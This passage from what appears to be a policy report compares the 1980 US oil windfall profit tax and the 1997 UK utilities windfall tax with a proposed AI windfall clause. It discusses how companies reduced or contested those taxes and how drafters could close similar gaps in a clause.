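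The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983). The justices reasoned that Congress may treat a region as a separate class if it has neutral grounds, and they found such grounds in the Arctic climate and the cost of drilling. The average onshore well in Alaska cost $3.18 million, against $292,000 in Louisiana, the next most expensive state in the comparison. The exemption covered 5.1% of Alaska's output, while 82.6% was taxable, so it did not favour the state as a whole.

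The Christian Science Monitor's *Top court upholds oil windfall tax* reported that the government expected some $66 billion from the tax at stake in the case. The challengers had to pay the tax before contesting it. The Treasury already held the 1980 payments, and the Wyoming court had suspended its order to refund them until the appeal was over.

The oil industry was divided. Texas, Louisiana and an association of independent producers opposed the tax in the Supreme Court, but Atlantic Richfield and Standard Oil filed briefs supporting the government. Both companies had large interests in northern Alaska, and they may have cared more about keeping the exemption than about ending the tax.

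### Arguments over price and cost

Other disputes were about the numbers in the formula. Most oil had an obvious selling price, but most of the oil from Prudhoe Bay, the huge Alaskan field that Congress had left taxable, had no selling price in the field because the companies shipped it to their own refineries or exchanged it for oil elsewhere. They had to calculate a price by estimating the oil's value at its destination and subtracting the cost of transport.

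GAO found that the companies valued their oil in different ways. Atlantic Richfield (Arco) started from the price of similar oil on the Gulf Coast, even though most of its Alaskan oil went to California. Exxon made a separate estimate for each coast, while Standard Oil of Ohio used the prices its customers paid. Some companies valued the oil when it left the well and others when it reached the refinery two or three months later. Companies also disagreed about which handling costs to deduct and how to charge for their own tankers. For December 1982, six companies valued the same kind of oil on the Gulf Coast at between $29.00 and $31.05 a barrel.

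The tax on this field came to $1.04 billion in 1982. About 1.3 million barrels a day were taxable at 70%, so each ten-cent reduction in the constructed price saved the companies a combined $33 million or so a year. An accountant could defend several of the methods in good faith, but the companies presumably knew which ones produced a lower tax.

The IRS issued two rulings in 1983 that narrowed the differences, and it was still drafting detailed guidance in 1984. Another federal agency had held hearings for six years on pipeline charges, which the companies also deducted, without settling them. IRS officials expected to propose substantial changes to past bills, mostly increases. In July 1988 The Wall Street Journal reported that the IRS was demanding $1 billion in back taxes from Arco, though the demand does not establish what Arco owed. The Congressional Research Service cites the story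 in connection with claims that companies had underestimated market prices.

The 90% limit produced another set of claims. By the end of 1985, adjustments had reduced the total tax reported by first purchasers and other withholding agents from $83.7 billion to $77.8 billion. According to Chung, the limit was the more frequent reason for these adjustments, and the agents' own errors were the other. Producers claimed any remaining overpayment on their income tax returns. The $5.9 billion reduction doesn't measure avoidance, because Congress intended producers to pay less on oil that was expensive to produce. But the limit made the tax depend on production costs, which Congress had otherwise designed it to ignore. To check a claim, an auditor had to examine the cost of producing oil from a particular property, and GAO listed such claims among the main difficulties for IRS examiners. Refunds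 and corrections continued long after the tax ended, and between 1991 and 1998 the government paid back a net $1.1 billion, mostly for overpayments.

### Moving oil into a cheaper tier

Producers could also lawfully reduce their tax by getting their oil into a lower tier. Lawyers saw this early. *Crude Oil "Windfall Profit" Tax Act of 1980* (Logan, 1980) describes "compliance planning opportunities" that had come to light within months of the tax taking effect.

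The tax's main weakness was that the amount owed could depend on what counted as one "property". Oil counted as newly discovered if it came from a property that had produced nothing in 1978, and as stripper oil if the wells on a property averaged no more than 10 barrels a day. Suppose a company had pumped oil from one end of a large lease for years and then drilled at the other end. The new well's oil belonged in Tier I if the whole lease was one property, but if the company could treat the untouched end as a separate property, the oil fell in Tier III and the company owed about $9 a barrel less at 1980 prices.

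The rules were supposed to prevent this by defining each property by the right to produce oil as it stood in 1972. GAO's *Uncertainties About the Definition and Scope of the Property Concept* (1982) reported that IRS examiners did not know about the 1972 date and had been approving tier classifications without checking each lease against it. GAO warned that producers could reduce the tax "substantially" by creating new properties, but it did not estimate how much revenue the government had lost. The Treasury and the IRS later carried out GAO's recommendations to clarify the definition and retrain examiners.

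The tax borrowed definitions from the price-control rules, which companies were already contesting in court. GAO pointed out in its *Review of DOE Efforts To Enforce Crude Oil Pricing Regulations* that a successful challenge to those rules could disrupt the tax too.

The 1981 exemptions were different because producers who used them were following the law as Congress had rewritten it, so their success was political. Producers had many chances to seek such changes, since almost every tax law between 1980 and 1988 amended the windfall tax in some way. But a 1982 law went against them, raising the tax on Alaskan oil by about $150 million a year.

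Fraud is the hardest of the three to measure. GAO's *IRS' Administration of the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1980* (1984) did not estimate how much tax criminals evaded, but it identified places where fraud could occur. One was oil that changed hands several times, which made it harder to check that someone had withheld the tax at the first sale. Another was "tank bottoms", the residue that settles in storage tanks. The regulations did not define crude oil clearly enough to show how the tax applied to this residue, and a dishonest seller could presumably pass off ordinary oil as residue. The Treasury drafted rules on tank bottoms but dropped them in January 1986, because falling prices had left no windfall to tax. GAO also urged the IRS to have its criminal investigators start gathering information, which suggests that they had done little about the tax in its first four years.

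Congress gave the IRS no extra money or staff to administer the tax, which GAO later described as perhaps the largest and most complex ever imposed on an American industry. A year after the Act passed, no single official was responsible day to day for coordinating the IRS departments' work on the tax, according to GAO's *Federal Government Efforts To Administer the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act* (1981). Because enforcement was so thin, the lack of a figure for fraud or improper classification is weak evidence that either was rare.

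### Did producers pump less?

Producers could also reduce their tax by leaving oil in the ground. American producers could not pass the tax on to their customers, because refiners could buy untaxed imports at the world price. The tax therefore lowered what producers received for each barrel and gave them a reason to pump less.

The Congressional Research Service estimated how much the tax reduced domestic oil production by assuming different elasticities, which measure how strongly output responds to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a 10% fall in price reduces output by 5%. Its table gives the loss between 1980 and 1986 as 1.2% of domestic production at an elasticity of 0.2, 3.0% at 0.5 and 4.8% at 0.8. Its summary, however, gives the upper figure as 8.0%. The table lists 8.0% as the loss relative to imports at an elasticity of 0.5, so the figure may have come from the wrong column.

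The economist Nirupama Rao, in *Taxes and U.S. Oil Production*, measured how oil production responded to the tax. Earlier studies had compared national output with national prices over time and mostly found almost no response. Rao assembled monthly records for more than 75,000 California oil wells from 1977 to 1985. Two wells could produce the same grade of oil in the same month but face different tax rates because one was older or had a different output history. Rao used those differences in tax rates to separate the effect of the tax from factors that affected all wells at once, such as expectations about future prices, and from lasting differences between wells.

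Output fell by about 3% when the after-tax price fell by 10%. The published version, Rao's *Taxes and US Oil Production* (2018), puts this elasticity between 0.295 and 0.371. Applying that range to the Congressional Research Service's calculation implies a loss of about 1.8% to 2.2% of national output, well below the Service's upper estimate.

Operators responded almost entirely by pumping wells more slowly rather than taking them out of use. A 10% change in the after-tax price changed the share of wells out of use by only about one percentage point. Wells that flowed under natural pressure, where changing the rate is expensive, showed no clear response.

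Rao also tested whether operators avoided tax by shifting production between tiers. Many leases had wells in more than one tier, so an operator could pump less from the heavily taxed wells and more from the others. Oil companies usually measured output for a whole lease and then divided it among the wells using periodic tests, so an operator might also have reassigned output in its records without changing what it pumped. If either kind of shifting was common, output from individual wells should have responded to the tax much more than output from whole leases. Rao found an elasticity of 0.295 for wells and 0.245 for leases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

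This is good evidence against widespread shifting, but it is weaker for leases with both Tier I and Tier III wells, where the temptation to shift was greatest. There, the estimates were 0.441 for wells and 0.359 for leases, and the second was so imprecise that moderate shifting could have gone undetected. The method would also fail to detect an operator who reclassified a whole property.

Few operators seem to have held back output to qualify for the stripper rate. Doing so meant keeping a well's average output to 10 barrels a day for a year, for a rate 10 percentage points lower. Rao's results also barely changed when stripper wells were excluded.

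The estimates may not apply to all American oil. California's crude is unusually heavy and expensive to extract, which could make its producers more sensitive to tax. Producers also had a reason to wait because the tax was due to expire, so Rao regards the figures as an upper limit for a permanent tax. But the study covers only existing wells and does not measure exploration that companies delayed or abandoned.

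### Repeal

Ronald Reagan campaigned for repeal in 1980, but the tax survived for most of his two terms. It raised nearly $55 billion before offsets between 1981 and 1983, when budget deficits were very large. Oil prices then fell from about $30 a barrel in the autumn of 1985 to just over $10 the next summer. In fiscal 1987 the tax raised $15 million, but producers still had to file the paperwork and the IRS still had to process it.

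By then the industry attracted more sympathy. Oil and gas extraction lost about a third of its jobs between 1982 and 1988, and imports rose from 32% of American oil consumption in 1985 to nearly 38% in 1986. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to add repeal to a trade bill, the House accepted the bill by 312 votes to 107, and Reagan signed it in August 1988. The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress would have repealed the tax if it had still been raising significant revenue.

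Opponents of repeal replied that the government had already paid most of the cost of setting up the system, and that the tax would raise money again if prices recovered. After the repeal, the price of American oil rose from about $16 a barrel at the beginning of July 1990 to nearly $32 in August, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The tax's phase-out would not yet have begun. A Tier I barrel would have sold for over $12 more than the 1988 base price, and an integrated company would have owed 70% of the difference, or about $8.70. Adjusting the base price for two more years of inflation would have made the tax slightly lower.

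## How did the 1997 UK utilities tax work, and who ended up paying?

The UK windfall tax raised almost exactly the amount the government had forecast, about £5.2 billion. Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, gives the receipts as £2,610 million in December 1997 and £2,614 million in December 1998, with nothing afterwards. The British government was taxing profits that companies had already earned, whereas the American forecasters had to guess at future oil prices.

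### The case for the tax

Conservative governments privatised the utilities by flotation, selling shares to the public and listing them on the stock exchange. Many of the new companies were monopolies, so regulators capped their prices. A typical cap rose each year by less than inflation and lasted about four years. A company that cut its costs faster than the cap required could keep the extra profit until the regulator reset the cap.

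In the Commons debate on the tax (Hansard, *Charge to windfall tax*), the Treasury minister Geoffrey Robinson repeated Labour's complaint that the Conservatives had sold the companies too cheaply. He also argued that the first price caps had been too loose and so a bad deal for customers. The Independent reported that an all-party committee of MPs had also concluded that regulation was too lenient in the years after the sales.

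Peter Lilley, who led for the Conservatives, replied that the later profits were "unforeseen and unforeseeable" when the government sold the shares. Malcolm Bruce, a Liberal Democrat, added that a government selling shares to the public almost has to price them low, because unsold shares would embarrass it. These points partly excuse the ministers who set the prices, but taxpayers still received less than the companies turned out to be worth.

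The companies had years of warning. According to The Independent, Labour hinted at a levy in its 1992 manifesto and firmly committed to one a year later. Marketing Week's *Utilites data taxes Labour* (1997) instead dates the first proposal to October 1994. Labour hired the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to design the tax before the 1997 election. Its 1997 manifesto did not name the companies that would pay.

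### The formula

The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* compared two values for each company. One was the flotation value, the number of shares multiplied by the price at which the government had offered them. The other was what the Act called the value "in profit-making terms", which was nine times the company's average annual profit, after ordinary tax, in its first four full financial years after flotation. The company owed 23% of the gap:

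tax = 0.23 × (9 × average annual profit − flotation value)

Suppose the government floated a company at £1,000 million and it then earned £200 million a year. Nine times £200 million is £1,800 million, so the windfall was £800 million and the company owed 23% of that, or £184 million.

The formula looks like a tax on an undervalued sale, but it is also a tax on profits. Call the total profit over the four years P and the flotation value F. The average annual profit is then P/4, and the formula becomes:

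tax = 0.23 × (9P/4 − F)

Taking 9/4 outside the brackets gives:

tax = 0.23 × 9/4 × (P − 4F/9) = 0.5175 × (P − 4F/9)

A company therefore owed nothing on its profits over the four years up to four-ninths of its flotation value, and 51.75% of any profit above that. The company in the example earned £800 million against a threshold of £444.4 million, and 51.75% of the difference is again £184 million.

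Robinson told MPs that nine was roughly the lowest average price-to-earnings ratio (market value divided by annual profit) among the taxed sectors. Water had the lowest, at 9.2, which the government rounded down. Lilley thought the ratio for comparable American utilities was closer to six. At six, the company in the example would have owed £46 million, a quarter of its actual bill.

A more serious weakness was that the formula did not distinguish between a company that had been sold too cheaply and one that was well run. For example, a company sold for £500 million, five times its annual profit of £100 million, would owe £92 million if its profit never changed. A company with the same initial profit that sold for £900 million, a fair price under the formula, would owe £207 million if it then doubled its profit by cutting costs. Godsmark (1997) reported in *Budget '97* that an analyst at NatWest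 Markets made this criticism the day after the Budget. Ministers could answer that loose price caps had allowed the second company to keep its savings, but the formula did not measure how loose each cap had been.

The Act also based the tax on the accounts of the whole corporate group, so a water company that had lost money on a hotel chain or a foreign venture owed less than an otherwise similar one that had only supplied water.

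### Why there was little to avoid

By July 1997 nearly all the taxed profits were in accounts that the companies had already filed. Utilities could not reduce those profits retroactively, whereas oil producers in 1980 could still pump less or look for a lower tax tier. Companies had also prepared those accounts for shareholders and lenders, who generally want to see high profits.

The Act closed most of the remaining gaps:

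- If a company had reduced its reported profit by setting money aside for the expected tax, the calculation added the money back.
- If a company had split in two since flotation, as British Gas had, the two successors shared the bill in proportion to their market values.
- If a company had not yet filed its accounts for a relevant year, the Inland Revenue could estimate the profit and demand payment anyway.
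- Unlike the American oil companies, the utilities could not deduct the windfall tax from their taxable profits.

The long warning gave some companies a theoretical chance to respond. The 12 regional electricity companies floated in 1990, so their four taxed years ended around 1995, after Labour had announced its plan. But Labour had not yet published a formula, and until the Budget outsiders were still estimating the tax on other bases, such as shareholders' returns. A company that held down its profits might therefore have saved no tax.

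Because the tax was retrospective, the government could also use rates that would have been absurd in a tax on future profits. Railtrack, which owned the railway lines, had been private for less than a year when its taxed period ended, so the formula scaled up 316 days of profit to a full year and multiplied the result by nine. Each extra pound of profit in those 316 days cost Railtrack £2.39 in tax. If its managers had known this in advance, they would have had a strong incentive to earn less.

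Companies could still influence the law itself. Before the election, The Independent's *Labour windfall begins to rot* reported that British Gas and the two Scottish electricity companies were likely to escape the tax, but all three ended up paying. British Telecom (BT) had its bill cut roughly in half, because the Act reduced the tax in proportion where the government had sold no more than 85% of a company at flotation. The government had sold only about half of BT in 1984. There was a reasonable argument for the rule, since the public still owned the other half and shared in any rise in its value.

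The Chancellor, Gordon Brown, abolished a separate levy on gas in the same Budget. Godsmark reported that this would cancel out most of the £191 million windfall tax bill for Centrica, British Gas's supply business, and that company sources confirmed it. Rival gas suppliers complained that Centrica had been given a deal.

Although the tax fell on past profits, Chennells warned that companies might still not believe the government's promise never to repeat it. Lilley gave them a reason for doubt: ministers were using a temporary tax to justify an employment programme that would need money every year. *Labour and business taxes* (Bond, Klemm and Simpson, 2001) found that the government had so far kept its promise and had resisted taxing banks or North Sea oil producers in the same way. That finding covered only four years of one government. Later governments were free to decide differently,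 and in 2022 a Conservative chancellor introduced a new levy on North Sea profits.

### Who got the bills, and what the money funded

The tax covered 32 companies, one of which, the nuclear generator British Energy, turned out to owe nothing. Godsmark's figures from the day after the Budget, with BT's later accounts, give this breakdown:

| Companies | Windfall tax |
|---|---|
| Electricity companies | £2.1 billion |
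| Ten water companies | £1.65 billion |
| BG and Centrica, the successors to British Gas | £704 million |
| BT | £510 million |
| BAA, which owned Heathrow and Gatwick airports | £70 million to £100 million |
| Railtrack | roughly £150 million (what remains of the total) |

Companies paid the tax in two instalments, due on 1 December 1997 and 1 December 1998. Robinson told MPs that the first had arrived "in full and on time" and thanked the companies for their co-operation (Hansard, 1998). He later confirmed that they had also paid the second in full.

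The government allocated £2.6 billion to a welfare-to-work programme for people aged 18 to 24, £1.3 billion to school buildings and equipment, and £500 million to older long-term unemployed people. By the end of March 1998 it had received £2.6 billion from the tax and spent an estimated £143 million, according to Hansard. Bond and colleagues point out that the link between the tax and the programme was only notional. If ministers had said that the windfall tax was paying for defence and other taxes for the programme, nothing of substance would have changed.

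### The threats to sue

Several companies had talked of going to court, BT most aggressively. Between the election and the Budget, its chairman, Sir Iain Vallance, said that the board would have a "fiduciary duty" to challenge the tax if it applied to BT, according to The Independent's *BT would challenge windfall tax in court*. BAA took legal advice, and British Gas declined to rule out a case. Press reports named Anglian Water and Eastern Electricity as possible challengers. The generator National Power had earlier planned to ask its lawyers about European law, but when it launched a public campaign for exemption, its chief executive said that a legal challenge was "not high on our agenda", according to The Independent's *National Power joins tax revolt*.

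The companies had little hope in the British courts, which cannot strike down an Act of Parliament in the way that the Wyoming court struck down the oil tax. Labour had published a legal opinion saying so in February 1997. Lawyers therefore looked to European law, where they saw two possible arguments:

- The tax might discriminate against owners from other European countries. A French company, for example, owned Northumbrian Water.
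- The tax might amount to illegal state aid for untaxed competitors. BT argued that taxing it would in effect subsidise Mercury, a rival telephone company.

Lawyers disagreed about the state aid argument. In The Lawyer's *EC unlikely to spike Labour's windfall tax plan, say lawyers*, Malcolm Nicholson of Slaughter and May asked how the European Commission could call BT disadvantaged when the company had 90% of the market. David Hall of Linklaters & Paines, which acted for BT, thought there was "an issue there".

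Delaying payment would have helped the companies even if they eventually lost. Some electricity and water companies hoped to withhold payment while BT fought the case for everyone. But Godsmark reported in a second article that a leading tax lawyer had told one utility it would have to pay on time unless it joined the lawsuit itself. This meant a company could not use BT's challenge to delay payment without taking on the cost and bad publicity of suing.

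Nobody seems to have sued over the tax in Britain or Europe. The Welsh utility Hyder announced within days of the Budget that it would not challenge it. BT had expected a bill of up to £1 billion. When the bill turned out to be around £500 million, Vallance called it "considerably lower than earlier speculation" and the company said the chances of a court fight were receding. If BT's directors had a duty to sue, it is hard to see why halving the bill would have released them from it. The threat looks more like bargaining, or a calculation that a weak case was worth bringing for £1 billion but not for half as much.

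BT also wanted the government's permission to broadcast entertainment over its telephone lines and to buy the rest of the mobile network Cellnet. Tech Monitor reported that it was looking for concessions in return for accepting the tax. Regulators would soon be setting the other utilities' prices again, and Bruce suspected that many of these companies would rather pay a windfall tax than face tighter regulation. The companies' prompt payment is poor evidence that they accepted Labour's argument about fairness, because they had weak legal grounds for a challenge and would still have had to deal with the government if they sued.

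### PPL, Entergy and the American tax credit

American owners of British utilities went to court in the United States to try to recover their share of the tax from their own government. The US taxed its companies on foreign income but gave them a credit for foreign "income, war profits, and excess profits taxes", so that they did not pay twice on the same profit. A credit reduces a company's US tax bill by a dollar for each dollar of foreign tax, whereas a deduction reduces only its taxable income and would have saved 35 cents at the 35% rate of the time. Companies could not claim a credit for a foreign tax on the value of a business, so the courts had to decide whether the UK tax was a tax on profits or on value.

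PPL, an American energy company, owned a quarter of South Western Electricity, whose windfall tax bill was £90.4 million. On its 1997 tax return, PPL claimed a credit for its share of the bill, which the IRS refused. The US Tax Court sided with PPL in 2010, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 2011. Entergy, another American company, had bought London Electricity and was making the same claim. In 2012 the Fifth Circuit, a different appeals court, ruled in Entergy's favour. Whether an American company could claim the credit now depended on which court heard its appeal, so the Supreme Court took PPL's case. Vermeer and Greenstein (2014) put the credits at stake at $488 million for three American companies.

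The IRS argued that American courts had to accept the rate and tax base as written in the Act, which described a 23% tax on the difference between two values. PPL argued from the formula itself. The multiplier of nine was fixed, and the taxed period was the same length for 27 of the 32 companies, so only profits and flotation values varied between those companies. The tax therefore rose with profit above a threshold, which in PPL's view made it an excess profits tax regardless of what Parliament called it.

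All nine justices agreed with PPL. Their decision in *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner*, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Holds U.K. Windfall Tax Is Creditable* (2013), rests on the principle that "tax law deals in economic realities, not legal abstractions". In the opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas called the value in profit-making terms "completely fictitious", because no one valuing a company at flotation could have known what it would earn over the next four years. He rearranged the formula much as above and got a rate of 51.71%. This is slightly below 51.75% because four years contain 1,461 days, including a leap day, whereas the Act multiplied average daily profit by 365.

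The Third Circuit had worried that algebra like this could turn almost any tax into an income tax. US regulations denied a credit for a tax on an artificially inflated figure, such as 105% of a company's receipts. But a 20% tax on 105% of receipts is the same as a 21% tax on actual receipts, so a company could avoid the rule by restating the rate. Thomas answered that the British formula started from companies' actual profits, after costs. If receipts are inflated but costs are not, the resulting figure isn't profit, and changing the rate doesn't turn a tax on that figure into a tax on profit.

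Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the decision but found a different argument persuasive. Thomas's algebra gives a single rate only for the 27 companies with identical taxed periods. For Railtrack, it gives a rate of 239%, which no ordinary profits tax would charge. Sotomayor observed that because the formula used average profit, a company earning $100 million over four years would owe about the same as one earning $25 million in one year. Multiplying average profit by a price-to-earnings ratio is a common way to estimate a company's value, so on this view Parliament had taxed value. But the government had told the court to disregard the unusual companies, and Sotomayor declined to decide the case on an argument the government had not made.

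Entergy's case was not before the justices, but they adopted part of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in it, according to The Tax Adviser's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split on Creditability of U.K. Tax* (2013). PPL's case formally ended in August 2014, nearly 17 years after the utilities paid the first instalment. The litigation never threatened the British government's revenue, because the companies were fighting over who would reimburse them for the tax.

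### Who bore the cost

Lilley complained that almost none of the tax would come from the people Labour had criticised, such as highly paid directors and the investors who had bought shares at flotation and sold them at once. Chennells pointed out that because the government charged the companies, it did not directly tax the gains that past shareholders had made. Bond and colleagues write that the investors who made quick profits were "long gone" by the time of the tax.

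In the earlier example, investors who bought the company for £1,000 million and soon sold it for £1,800 million made £800 million and paid no windfall tax. The buyers paid full price and received no windfall, but their company later got a bill for £184 million, about a tenth of what they had paid. ScottishPower was in a similar position. It faced a combined bill of £317 million, of which £224 million came from Manweb and Southern Water, two utilities it had bought after their privatisation.

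Once investors expected the tax, they would have paid less for the shares, so the lower price compensated later buyers. Bond and colleagues conclude that the tax fell on whoever held the shares when the news reached the market. According to Tax Adviser's *Experts debate windfall taxes* (2022), Chris Sanger, who advised on the tax in 1997, said the long lead-in had allowed the market to adjust before the Budget. So the losers were mainly people who owned utility shares while Labour's plan was becoming credible, though some of them may have bought at flotation and still been well ahead. Lilley said that nearly two-thirds of the shares belonged to pension funds or were held on their behalf, which would make future pensioners the largest group of losers.

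American taxpayers also paid part of the tax. The whole tax was worth about $8.3 billion at the exchange rate of the time, so the $488 million of credits shifted about 6% of its cost from the owners of British utilities to the US Treasury.

How much customers paid is harder to establish. Brown promised that the tax would not affect prices, investment or jobs. Anglian Water replied that it would have to borrow £170 million to pay its bill, at a cost of £12 million to £15 million a year, and that this would affect the size and timing of future price cuts. Customers might not notice that a price cut was smaller than it would have been without the tax. Lilley divided £5.2 billion by 19 million households and told each to expect to lose about £270, but they would lose that much only if the companies could pass on the whole tax, which depended partly on the regulators. The Economics Observatory's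 *Levies on energy profits* reports that later research on the tax was mostly critical and that one study linked it to job losses.

Investors do not seem to have expected customers to bear the whole cost. Marketing Week reported that utility shares soared in April 1997 on news that Labour might seek only £3 billion from the tax, instead of £5 billion to £10 billion. If the companies could have passed the entire tax on to customers, a smaller tax would have made little difference to their share prices.

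## What carries over from a compulsory tax to a voluntary pledge?

A windfall clause most resembles the 1980 and 1997 taxes in needing a formula that separates exceptional gains from ordinary ones. In each case, someone also has to apply the formula to companies that would rather pay less. The clause differs mainly in who agrees to the formula and who can change it.

| | US oil tax, 1980 | UK utilities tax, 1997 | Windfall clause |
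|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies pay? | Congress | Parliament | Each company, for itself |
| When is the tax base known? | When a producer sells each barrel | Before the law passed, for nearly all companies | Possibly decades after signing, or never |
| What does the formula measure? | The price of a barrel above a base price | Nine times average profit, minus flotation value | The group's pre-tax profit as a share of GWP |
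| Who collects? | Mostly the first purchasers of the oil, for the IRS | The Inland Revenue | The distributor |
| Who can change the terms? | Congress | Parliament | The signatory and the distributor, by agreement |
| Does it bind rivals? | Domestic producers, apart from exempt oil, but not foreign ones | Other privatised utilities, but not newer competitors | Only rivals that sign |

The taxes are most informative about measuring profits. Oil companies, utilities and AI developers all decide how to organise their businesses and prepare their accounts, so the way companies handled the taxes is fair evidence about whether a signatory would keep its profits where the clause covers them.

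### Definitions, thresholds and exemptions

Oil companies argued for years about what counted as one property and what Alaskan oil was worth. A windfall clause would avoid some disputes of this kind because it covers a group's entire profit, so nobody has to decide which part came from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that people could argue about the true size of gross world product, but think careful drafting can keep the risk of costly disputes low.

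The amounts at stake make that look optimistic. For a company whose profit P is between 1% and 10% of GWP (G), the illustrative function is:

amount owed = 0.01 × 0.009G + 0.20 × (P − 0.01G) = 0.2P − 0.00191G

The company therefore owes $1.91 billion less for every trillion dollars that statisticians add to GWP. In the 2060 example, a 5% upward revision would save it about $26 billion a year. The method of converting national incomes into dollars matters even more. Using rates that allow for lower prices in poorer countries, instead of market exchange rates, currently makes the world economy well over 50% larger. Drafters can settle this in a sentence if they do so before that much money depends on the answer.

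Profit is harder to define, because accounting rules will change over the decades and companies have some choice in how to apply them. Gains on shares and changes in the value of convertible notes have already moved Nvidia's and Anthropic's reported results by tens of billions of dollars. A signatory would know which treatment of these items would reduce its payment, as the oil companies at Prudhoe Bay presumably did.

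A clear formula can still miss the windfall. Italy's 2023 levy on banks was based on growth in a bank's interest margin, the difference between the interest it receives and pays. Moretti and Di Carlo (2023) objected that this ignored the cost of unpaid loans and the years of very thin margins when interest rates were close to zero. The clause allows for such costs because it starts from pre-tax profit, but it applies its thresholds to each company separately. If five signatories each earned 0.9% of GWP, they would together earn 4.5% of GWP and owe 0.04% of GWP. A single company with the same total profit would owe 0.709%, nearly 18 times as much. The clause would collect very little from an AI boom whose profits were enormous but spread evenly across companies.

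Exemptions are the other weakness that a clause could inherit. In May 2022 the UK introduced the Energy Profits Levy on North Sea oil and gas profits, with an allowance to encourage investment. The Economics Observatory calculated the relief for a company that invested £100 million in further extraction once the levy had risen to 35%. The company could deduct the spending from three taxes with a combined rate of 75%, which saved it £75 million, and extra allowances saved it another £16.4 million. It bore only £8.6 million of the cost itself. About £45 million of the relief came from the new levy, although the levy's rate was only 35%. If the company instead spent the £100 million on reducing emissions from production, it received £109.25 million of relief.

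The illustrative clause contains no allowances. But O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to be able to reinvest enough to stay competitive, and a signatory could cite that aim when asking for an allowance for data centres. It would have to persuade only the distributor, whereas oil producers had to persuade Congress to exempt them in 1981.

### Keeping profits out of reach

O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways a signatory might escape the clause without openly breaking it: moving profits to a related company, paying them out as dividends, and selling the AI that produces them.

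To stop companies from avoiding a windfall clause by moving profits into subsidiaries, its proponents would bind the parent company and count the profits of everything it owns. They point out that American companies could reduce their taxes by keeping earnings in foreign subsidiaries, because the tax was due only when they brought the money back to the US, and that a clause need not allow this delay. Parliament also used group accounts for the 1997 tax. That tax barely tested the method, because the utilities could not rearrange profits they had already reported, but the accounting is sound for companies that don't split up.

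A voluntary pledge works less well if the corporate group breaks up. British Gas had split in two before the 1997 tax, and Parliament made both successors pay. A signatory could similarly give its shareholders shares in a new AI company, which it would no longer own and which would not have signed the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts might treat a transfer of profits as fraudulent or as a breach of good faith. Either would be harder to show if the company had commercial reasons for the split, or if a competition authority had ordered it.

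Splitting a company in two would save money even if the clause bound both halves. A company earning 2% of GWP owes 0.209% of GWP, but two companies earning 1% each owe a total of 0.018%, which is over 90% less. To prevent this, drafters would need to require successors to sign the clause and together owe what a single company would.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a company may pay dividends only out of its surplus, which it must calculate after allowing for its debts, including any debt under the clause. If the clause is legally binding, this protects money the company already owes, but it gives less protection to payments for future years. Suppose a signatory above the 1% line borrows $1 trillion at 5% interest and pays it all to shareholders as a special dividend. The interest reduces its pre-tax profit by $50 billion a year and its payments to the distributor by $10 billion a year.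 The 1997 Act dealt with a related trick by adding back the money that utilities had set aside for the tax. A clause could likewise add back interest on money borrowed to pay shareholders.

A more ingenious reply covers selling assets. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause takes its share of that too. Suppose a signatory owns AI assets worth $3 trillion, and the clause would eventually take $2 trillion of that. Shareholders would lose from any sale below $3 trillion, and the distributor would get at least as much as it would have without the sale. Directors who accepted less than $3 trillion would be failing in their duty to shareholders.

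This is right for assets that everyone knows are valuable. A sale might even increase the distributor's share, because many years of profit would be counted in one year and more of it would fall into the higher brackets.

The reply fails if the signatory sells early. With the same discounting as before, the company's 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 was worth about $6.65 billion in 2019. The clause would take $649 million of this, leaving the signatory's shareholders with about $6 billion, while a buyer that had not signed could keep the full $6.65 billion. Both sides gain at any price between the two, so the directors' duty to shareholders would now be a reason to sell. The price would also be far below the level at which payments start, so a seller without large profits from elsewhere would owe nothing on it, and the distributor would have lost its claim to the windfall.

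Both taxes still applied after a change of ownership. The oil tax applied to a barrel regardless of who owned the field, and ScottishPower had to pay the bills of the utilities it had bought. A windfall clause could copy this by forbidding signatories to sell important AI assets to anyone who refuses to sign. Drafters would then have to define "AI asset" to cover licences, trained models and perhaps a research team that leaves together to start a company.

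A fourth route is to reinvest the money. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a badly designed formula might encourage unnecessary capital spending, but useful spending would also reduce the payments. A company above the 1% line that spends another $100 billion on research reports $100 billion less profit that year and owes $20 billion less. Spending on data centres has the same effect more slowly, because accountants spread the cost over the life of the equipment.

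If the investment succeeds, the company has only postponed its payments, since its later profits will be larger. Allowing this has some merit. Adam notes that North Sea taxation is close to a tax on cash flow, so high rates should not discourage investment. But the distributor might wait a very long time. Even without trying to avoid payment, a company that kept finding good investments could become extremely valuable while reporting little profit, and its shareholders could collect their gains by selling shares. Payments in shares, triggered by market value, would deal with this better than a stricter definition of profit.

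### A burden on signatories alone

The 1997 tax applied the same formula to the privatised utilities, but a company that signs a windfall clause might be the only one in its industry with such an obligation. O'Keefe and colleagues call it "a valid concern" that investors would prefer its rivals, which could offer higher returns on new capital. They add that if a clause unavoidably created perverse incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

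The taxes offer only weak evidence of what a company does when it owes a payment that its competitors don't. American oil producers competed with untaxed imports, and BT complained that the British tax would favour Mercury. The law had created the disadvantage in both cases, so the natural response was to lobby lawmakers or threaten to sue. A company that signed a windfall clause would have created its own disadvantage. It could ask the distributor to release it, whereas no taxpayer could ask a rival or a customer for such a release, and it could point to real harm if the distributor refused.

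The 1997 tax is also a limited guide because the profits it taxed already existed. The Institute for Government pointed out in 2022 that the Energy Profits Levy, which applied only to profits made after its announcement, was more likely than a retrospective tax to change companies' behaviour. A windfall clause would cover profits even further in the future. The Economics Observatory reports that researchers broadly oppose one-off windfall taxes, especially on future profits, because such taxes distort decisions and make investment riskier.

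AI profits on this scale may also never arrive. If they don't, a company could enjoy decades of goodwill from its promise without anyone learning whether it would have paid. The small early payments would provide some evidence, but a company that paid $1 billion a year without complaint might still refuse to pay $488 billion.

### The credibility problem in reverse

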